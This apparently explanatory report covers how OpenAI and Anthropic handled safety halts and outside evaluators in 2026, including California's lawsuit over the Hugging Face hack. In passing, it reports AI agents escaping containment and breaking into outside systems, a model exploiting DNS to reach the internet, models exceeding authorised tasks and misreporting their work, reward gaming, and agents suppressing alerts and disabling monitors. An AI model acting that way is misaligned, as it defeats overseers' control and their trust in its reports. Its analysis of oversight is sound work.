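On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. The state says OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

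OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. As quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI took the problem seriously, had strengthened its safeguards and had published detailed reports. His response addresses the claim that the company did nothing after the hack, but not the claim that it had earlier put speed first. No court has ruled on either claim.

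California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. Schedule pressure is a likely explanation if managers knew and carried on. But if nobody noticed, the monitoring was at fault, and giving safety staff more power to halt work would not have helped. Both kinds of failure occurred at Davis-Besse. Internal messages could show which occurred at OpenAI, if the case gets that far.

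The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably affect schedules more than a penalty of that size.

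### Who can say no

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders from different parts of the company, reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone he designates can approve or reject the recommendation.

The Safety and Security Committee is above them and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company. OpenAI (2025) stated that this committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with the company that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the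 Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting.

| Who at OpenAI | Answers to | Power | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | company leadership | recommends approval, more tests or stronger safeguards | no |
| Chief executive or his delegate | the board | makes the final decision | yes, subject to the board's oversight |
| Safety and Security Committee | the Foundation's board | oversees those decisions and can delay a release | yes, for a release |
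| Safety, security and research teams on call | company management | pause a run after a serious alert | yes, until someone allows a restart |

The committee's stated power to delay covers releases. For earlier stages, OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Because the wording is "may", a large training run could start without either body reviewing it.

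The teams in the last row have something close to stop-work authority. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages them, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, an arrangement that the doubters on NASA's Starliner flight lacked. Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's explanation in August, people had to carry it out. One of the three teams is the research staff, whose own work would stop.

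The US Navy gives a separate technical authority control of its safety rules, whereas OpenAI keeps that control within management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules. The advisory group, the head of safety systems and several executives can propose changes to it, and the legal department runs the process. The board committee receives material changes "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to approve them. However, the company must publish a record of material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days, so it can't loosen this framework unnoticed.

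Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version left the final decision on further training or release to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share it with the board before going ahead. Anthropic had also committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

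Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, the world may end up less safe. The argument is serious, and a plant operator can't easily make it, since one company's shutdown doesn't make another company's reactor more dangerous. But the change also makes a competitor's progress a reason to keep going, and independence from schedule pressure is supposed to keep that reason away from the people judging safety.

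### OpenAI's three halts

According to OpenAI's account, as relayed by the state of California, Hugging Face told OpenAI about the July attack days after it began. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

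A second reason for caution emerged on 7 August, when the company concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at that level needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. This rule, written in advance, was part of the reason Astra was delayed.

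That rule resembles a hold point, except that OpenAI decided both that the model had reached it and when to proceed. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. It had written those requirements during the halt. Both of its posts on the episode credit the decisions to "we" and name neither the advisory group nor the board committee.

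The next halt followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited an error in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

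Detection had improved since July, when OpenAI learned of a break-in from the victim. But according to the published accounts, OpenAI again decided both to stop work and to resume it.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and misreported what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model scored worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. In November, OpenAI still cited it as a model it was holding back.

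Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press by saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It is a good sign that a safety official spoke for the company. But under the framework, Jain's side advises the leadership, which decides, so the interview doesn't show whether Jain could have stopped the release if the chief executive had wanted it.

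### Anthropic's frozen environments

Anthropic halted some work before any public incident forced it to. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month because of the backlog of flawed tasks and the discovery that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach it to hide its thinking. The staff who had built the environments also tested and repaired them, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

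Around the same time, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their usual work. Of all the episodes of 2026, this is the closest to an oversight team being able to interrupt production. Executives presumably approved it, though, since a security team can't normally reassign 150 engineers on its own.

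The later halts followed incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during outside tests. Anthropic stopped cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks while it built a program to detect and block escape attempts. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better version of the program. Anthropic did not name an officer or committee that authorised the restart.

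Anthropic conceded in its September assessment of the incidents that the safety audits it ran before releasing its models "did not warn us" of misalignment so severe, so they had given it no reason to act sooner. A stronger right to halt work would not have helped here, just as it would not have helped at Davis-Besse in 2000.

### Authority or management discretion

These halts are evidence that managers at both companies will sometimes accept a real loss for safety, but only weak evidence that anyone could force them to. A proper test needs a case in which the safety staff wanted to stop and the executives wanted to continue, and the companies' accounts of the summer halts describe no such dispute. NASA had one over the Shuttle launch of July 2006, which went ahead despite the safety staff's objections.

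In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether voluntarily or because they have to. So far, developers have mostly done this voluntarily. Axios cautioned that market pressure would affect how long such efforts last. It also listed several safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI, including the previous head of safety systems. People leave for many reasons, but a new safety official may find it harder to resist a chief executive.

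OpenAI has since automated part of the power to stop. Its Control Room, announced in November 2026, gives every research job an identifier, and the software that runs a model requests permission before producing output. A monitoring model can order a stop that takes effect within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If Control Room fails, requests to frontier research models are blocked until it recovers. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case, the kind of document that BAE prepared for the Nimrod.

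Automating the stop removes the career fears that kept refinery workers at Richmond from shutting down a leaking unit. Software can also monitor work at a scale no human inspector could manage. But people at OpenAI, who can be under schedule pressure, still set the alarm's sensitivity, approve the safety cases and decide what happens after a stop. The monitors are also vulnerable to interference from the models they check. According to the Associated Press's account of Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

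OpenAI could provide more information with little effort by publishing how often its leadership rejected the advisory group's advice, and why. The British rule on rejected nuclear safety advice is a precedent. A count of zero would be ambiguous, since advisers may avoid recommendations they expect leadership to reject, but a few published rejections would show that the group is prepared to object.

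### An auditor who reports to the board

Gomez and colleagues propose giving frontier developers an internal audit function like those of banks and listed companies. A chief audit executive would lead it and report directly to the board. The board would approve an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, which would keep research managers from choosing what the auditors examine. Jonas Schuett had argued in 2024 that internal audit could cover organisational risks that model tests miss.

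The auditors could work at three levels:

- At the level of the model, they would check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves. These audits go out of date quickly, need scarce specialists and can delay a release.
- At the level of the surrounding systems, they would check access controls, logs, monitoring and the response to incidents.
- At the level of governance, they would check who can approve or override a release and whether warnings reach the board. This costs least and delays engineers least.

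The problems of 2026 suggest that the second level deserves more attention than it gets. An auditor could have found the gap at OpenAI before July by comparing a list of tool-using runs with a list of monitored ones. At Anthropic, an auditor could have had someone else review a sample of the dismissed warnings. Neither check requires understanding a frontier model better than the people who built it.

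If a developer makes a major release every 110 days, about three will come out between an auditor's annual visits. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies, with quick reviews or continuous auditing for those that change fastest. They also prefer a team led by an employee, with outside specialists doing some of the work. The employee could see the most sensitive material, and the specialists would add some independence from the company.

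The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, requires a company to assign responsibility for checking that it handles severe risks adequately, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company may use its own staff for these checks.

Reporting to the board would protect the auditor from pressure by a research director who has a launch date to meet. It would not give her the power to halt work, and it protects her only if board members want to hear bad news. Schuett questioned how independent an auditor could be in a fast-moving company run by its founders. Board members at such a company may owe their seats to a founder whose release schedule the audit could delay.

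The main objection to relying on an internal auditor is that she can't assure anyone outside the company. Her reports go to directors, who may keep them private, and the public learns only what the company decides to release. A regulator or a rival can't tell a scrupulous auditor from a compliant one, because the company's public statement would be the same either way. California alleges a version of this problem, saying that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than published material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively.

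Gomez and colleagues accept that in-house teams raise greater concerns about independence, and present internal audit as a complement to outside evaluation. An outside evaluator with a few weeks on site could use the internal auditor's files to see which warnings managers had already received, then re-check a sample of the auditor's findings, as in the Gujarat experiment. The developer would have to hand over the files, and under OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, announced in November 2026, access depends on what each evaluation needs.

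## The terms of outside audits at AI developers

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in an essay, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its main arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four narrower ones on 16 November.

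Embedded evaluators don't work for the developer, so its managers can't appraise them or pass them over for promotion. But the developer can influence them by deciding who comes in, how long they stay, which systems they see, whom they interview and what they may publish. The two companies set quite different terms.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, has agreements with both companies. It had already investigated OpenAI once, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, conducted that investigation.

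OpenAI and the researchers first planned two days on site. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, the inquiry took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records. Even with the extra visits, three people had at most 18 working days on site in total.

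They had far more material than three people could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged that these agents have much worse judgement than people. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones reported. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

METR's *Featured Research* page lists the inquiry among the projects for which METR accepts no compensation. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have, however, given METR access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and bill model use.

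OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, which was published on 26 August. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting.

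A ban on fees can't remove that kind of pressure. The auditing firm in the relief-valve example feared losing future contracts. METR had no fee to lose, but it can't do this work unless a developer gives it access.

### Negotiating over editorial control

Amodei had written that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two unnamed people then told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals, in their reports or by moving between companies. The measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same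 time.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

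These replies leave the developers a lot of control. Reuters saw one existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so a developer with that right has little need for a separate right to approve the full text. The companies' concern about confidentiality is genuine, because a description of how a model was trained may help a competitor copy it as well as help a reader judge its risks.

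Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the company Humane Intelligence, thought developers could use access as leverage over what evaluators report. She told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic seems to have softened its position by 8 October. On 14 October, METR published its own proposals for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

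### METR inside Anthropic

Under the arrangement announced the next day, six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

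Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch. An evaluator can therefore learn about a problem in informal conversation with someone she would not have known to interview.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, so far the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar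 publication rights but much deeper access.

A new evaluator may well make mistakes, and the developer should have a chance to correct them. But the tiers also let Anthropic decide when an evaluator has earned the right to publish freely, so an evaluator hoping to move up has a reason not to upset the company. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the criteria for moving up and letting someone else apply them.

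Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's requirements for evaluators, including that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also compares the arrangement to placing permanent bank examiners in the largest banks. The access is comparable, but the selection is not, because bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank can't choose or dismiss.

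### What Anthropic redacted

Within three weeks of the announcement, METR published a large report assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. The answer matters a great deal for safety because, if AI systems take over most of that work, each model could help build a more capable successor faster than people can check it. The answer also matters commercially because it depends on how Anthropic builds its models.

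According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. This right was broader than the categories announced in October. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

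METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Readers therefore know that something is missing, which is better than leaving the omissions unmarked. But they can't check METR's reasoning. That is a serious loss because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Outsiders can't tell whether another expert would have interpreted it differently.

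### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Each assessor has a separate subject:

- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.
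- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults.

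OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope before the work starts. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment, and it and OpenAI intend a second of about eight weeks in early 2027. That second assessment would include information on how test results affect release decisions, so it would come closest to auditing the company's management.

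Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, around 500 working days in total, which is far more than the Hugging Face inquiry had. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. They can query intermediate versions of a model, which helps show when a behaviour appeared. Apollo will report on the first claim separately from the other three.

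OpenAI may withhold data if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It also may not redact material merely for that reason, though it may remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects what it can conclude and what readers can check. These limits are sensible, but the intellectual property exception is broad enough that it could cover much of what an assessor would want to see.

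### What employees may tell Apollo

Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team turned off a monitor for a weekend to finish a training run on time. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records, if they are within the agreed scope. If it can't find proof, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI can decline, and Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

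This procedure protects OpenAI from rumours, and the engineer may have misunderstood what happened. Apollo's right to report a refusal should also discourage OpenAI from refusing too often. But the engineer has to expect that OpenAI will hear her story and may guess it came from her. If she isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before she has explained anything. She might reasonably say nothing, and the report would then contain no redaction or refused attestation.

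| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves each team member |
| Who pays | METR takes no compensation | METR takes none; no payment terms reported for the others |
| Scope | access roughly equal to that of internal risk teams | particular claims, tests or training runs, agreed beforehand |
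| Time | no end date reported | four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | authorised contacts for Apollo and Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes, Anthropic may redact | Apollo publishes, OpenAI may redact; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Power to halt work | none reported | none reported |

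Neither company has been reported to let an evaluator stop a training run or a release, or to promise a written answer if an evaluator recommends stopping. METR could presumably publish a finding that Anthropic should pause, since Anthropic can't veto its findings on risk. Anthropic would then face public criticism, which may matter to a company that has staked its reputation on safety, but it could continue its work.

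Timing also limits a report's usefulness. Apollo's four months are slightly longer than the usual gap between a developer's major releases, so OpenAI could release a new model before Apollo finishes. An evaluator who finds something urgent needs a quick way to reach someone who can stop the work, such as a member of the board committee that can delay OpenAI's releases.

### Critics of OpenAI's pilot

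Many AI safety researchers thought the November terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, via Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were very narrow and that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. The QA staff at Davis-Besse put their warning in a report, but at a company where employees communicate mainly by chat, a similar warning might exist only in a message.

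OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not already on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true, since Apollo will see unreleased models and data from reinforcement learning runs. But access within an agreed scope does not give assessors the freedom an employee has to look around.

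In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had brought them in voluntarily. He objected that none of the four would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. If he is right, the pilots are like functional safety assessments without the audit of procedures that IEC 61508 pairs with them.

The pilot falls short of the pledge, and OpenAI has not claimed that the pilot provides employee-like access. The second round of agreements in 2027 should make it clearer whether the company is abandoning the pledge or working towards it.

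### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the attack.

Korbak and Balesni both connect their dismissal to their dealings with evaluators. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

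Balesni wrote that he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he called the stated grounds a pretext and invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

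OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to a serious breach of trust beyond what the three fired researchers had described in their public letter. They denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings and wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They declined to discuss details because they generally keep employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes their statement at length.

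Outsiders can't determine who is right. OpenAI's silence on the details is normal for an employer and doesn't show that the accusations are false, but it leaves the public with no evidence for them. The former employees also have an interest in their own version. A rule on sensitive information is particularly hard to apply to someone in Korbak's job, since he could hardly help METR investigate without discussing such information. Written instructions on what he was allowed to share would have protected both him and the company. An independent person with access to the investigation file could settle much of the dispute without making the file public.

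The three former employees warned that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, its remaining staff know that METR's main contact lost his job about five weeks after METR published a report that embarrassed the company. Some will probably be more careful around the new assessors. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI kept METR, but on a narrower assignment than METR wanted.

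### Who funds the evaluators

An evaluator that refuses payment, as METR does, still needs income, and its donors can be close to the companies it assesses. METR invites donations on its website. Transluce, also a nonprofit, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees.

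All of this money came as unrestricted gifts, and Transluce received nothing directly from an AI developer. Under its policy, it does not accept funding that gives a funder editorial control. It had never carried out a paid evaluation when it last updated the policy, but the policy allows it to charge developers for evaluations in future if it discloses the payment.

Employees who give money to a safety group may want it to be strict, even with their own employer. But 38% of revenue is a large share to get from the staff of two companies in the same industry, and employees whose wealth is mostly company shares would lose money if a harsh report lowered the value of those shares. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI while receiving about five times as much from employees of OpenAI's main rival as from OpenAI's own. A critic could suspect bias in either direction. Publishing the figures at least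 lets readers consider this, and few auditors in other industries are as open.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mainly objects that evaluators are entangled with the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and people who move between organisations. One of METR's board members, for example, was its chief operating officer and a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman thinks predictions that AI will destroy humanity are for cranks, so he starts out unsympathetic to groups that take the risk seriously. His evidence shows close ties, but not that any of them changed a finding. The field is young and small, so most people qualified to evaluate a frontier model have probably worked for a developer or with someone who did.

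Goodfire has a different conflict. OpenAI, its client, might one day buy it, so Goodfire has more to gain from OpenAI's goodwill than an ordinary contractor does. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Turning down that much money suggests that its founders value their independence. Goodfire's main audience in the pilot is OpenAI's own researchers, and its work looks closer to consulting than to auditing.

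### AEF-1 and the evaluators' letter

Evaluators have proposed their own rules through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. Its public letter appeared on 18 September and had more than 200 signatories by October. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should keep full editorial control and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They should not be owned or governed by frontier developers, have other significant business with them, or be paid depending on what they find. In the letter, the forum also asks developers to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements.

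These conditions would allow a developer to choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee. The ban on other significant business would matter most for a firm such as Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, has agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models. A consulting firm of that size could earn far more from advising AI developers than from evaluating them, as accounting firms did with their audit clients.

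The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations (Requirement 2.3). Transluce designed its own policy to comply.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists several gaps in AEF-1:

- The check on employment does not cover recent jobs at the developer, past consulting or pending job offers.
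- Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they evaluate, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor to control them.
- The rules on family, friends and colleagues are weak.
- Donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- Nothing stops an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

He illustrates them with an invented brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a much better-paid job there.

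Job offers from developers to evaluators would be the easiest of these problems to fix. AEF-1 could adopt a cooling-off period like the one in the EPA's rule for chemical plants. A similar period for people moving from developers to evaluators would have a bigger drawback because it would exclude those who know the systems best. The hardest problem to fix is the pressure evaluators face when the developer decides whether they return, which METR and Redwood described in their own report. A disclosure rule can only warn readers about this pressure. Removing it would require someone other than the developer to decide which evaluators return.

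### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicates how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels differ mainly in how much auditors rely on what the company tells them.

AAL-1 was best practice when the proposal appeared, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to affect their conclusions.

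METR's arrangement with Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, because it combines broad access with a remit that covers the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's pilots are probably closer to AAL-1, since each covers a particular set of claims or tests. Nobody is close to AAL-4. For example, in the Hugging Face inquiry, METR noticed that transcripts were missing, but it could not have been sure of detecting carefully removed records.

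The scale measures confidence in the findings and does not replace the proposal's rules on independence, such as cooling-off periods, which AEF-1 lacks. Brundage and colleagues are less definite about fees. They recommend that the field urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Two of their other proposals would improve the current arrangements at little cost. First, findings would expire automatically once their assumptions stopped being true, for instance because the developer had changed the model. Second, auditors would give the full, unredacted report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, even if the public saw only a shortened version. The directors who can delay a release would then have all the evidence, and concern about competitors would not be a reason to withhold it from them.

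Employees of the evaluators METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write these proposals. They know the practical problems well, but they also stand to gain if audits become common. The paper does not present every author as endorsing every claim.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that the field is ready for audits in the strict sense. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. An audit needs criteria, such as the drawing an auditor at a nuclear plant compares a weld with, and there are no agreed criteria for a safe frontier model.

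Cotra wants evaluators to act more like scientists and publish as much evidence as they can. Companies could then learn from each other, outside scientists could help develop standards, and everyone could judge whether an evaluator had been competent or too friendly. Publishing the evidence would partly address the worry about developers choosing their own evaluators, because it makes a lenient report easier to recognise. Anthropic's redactions in November removed much of that protection from METR's largest report on the company. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and notes that METR did not publish the prompts or code it used in the Hugging Face inquiry.

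Her objection applies less to ordinary controls, such as monitoring and release procedures, which an auditor can already check.

### The White House Accord and the law

Independent evaluation is one of four measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September. Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord sets no terms for how the reviews should work, including who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what they may publish. OpenAI presented its four pilots as supporting its commitments under the Accord, but the promise is so general that almost any outside review could support it, even a week's review by one friendly evaluator.

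The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more specific terms. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose severe risks, in addition to running their own tests. The developer still appoints the evaluators itself. It may go without them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no one qualified.

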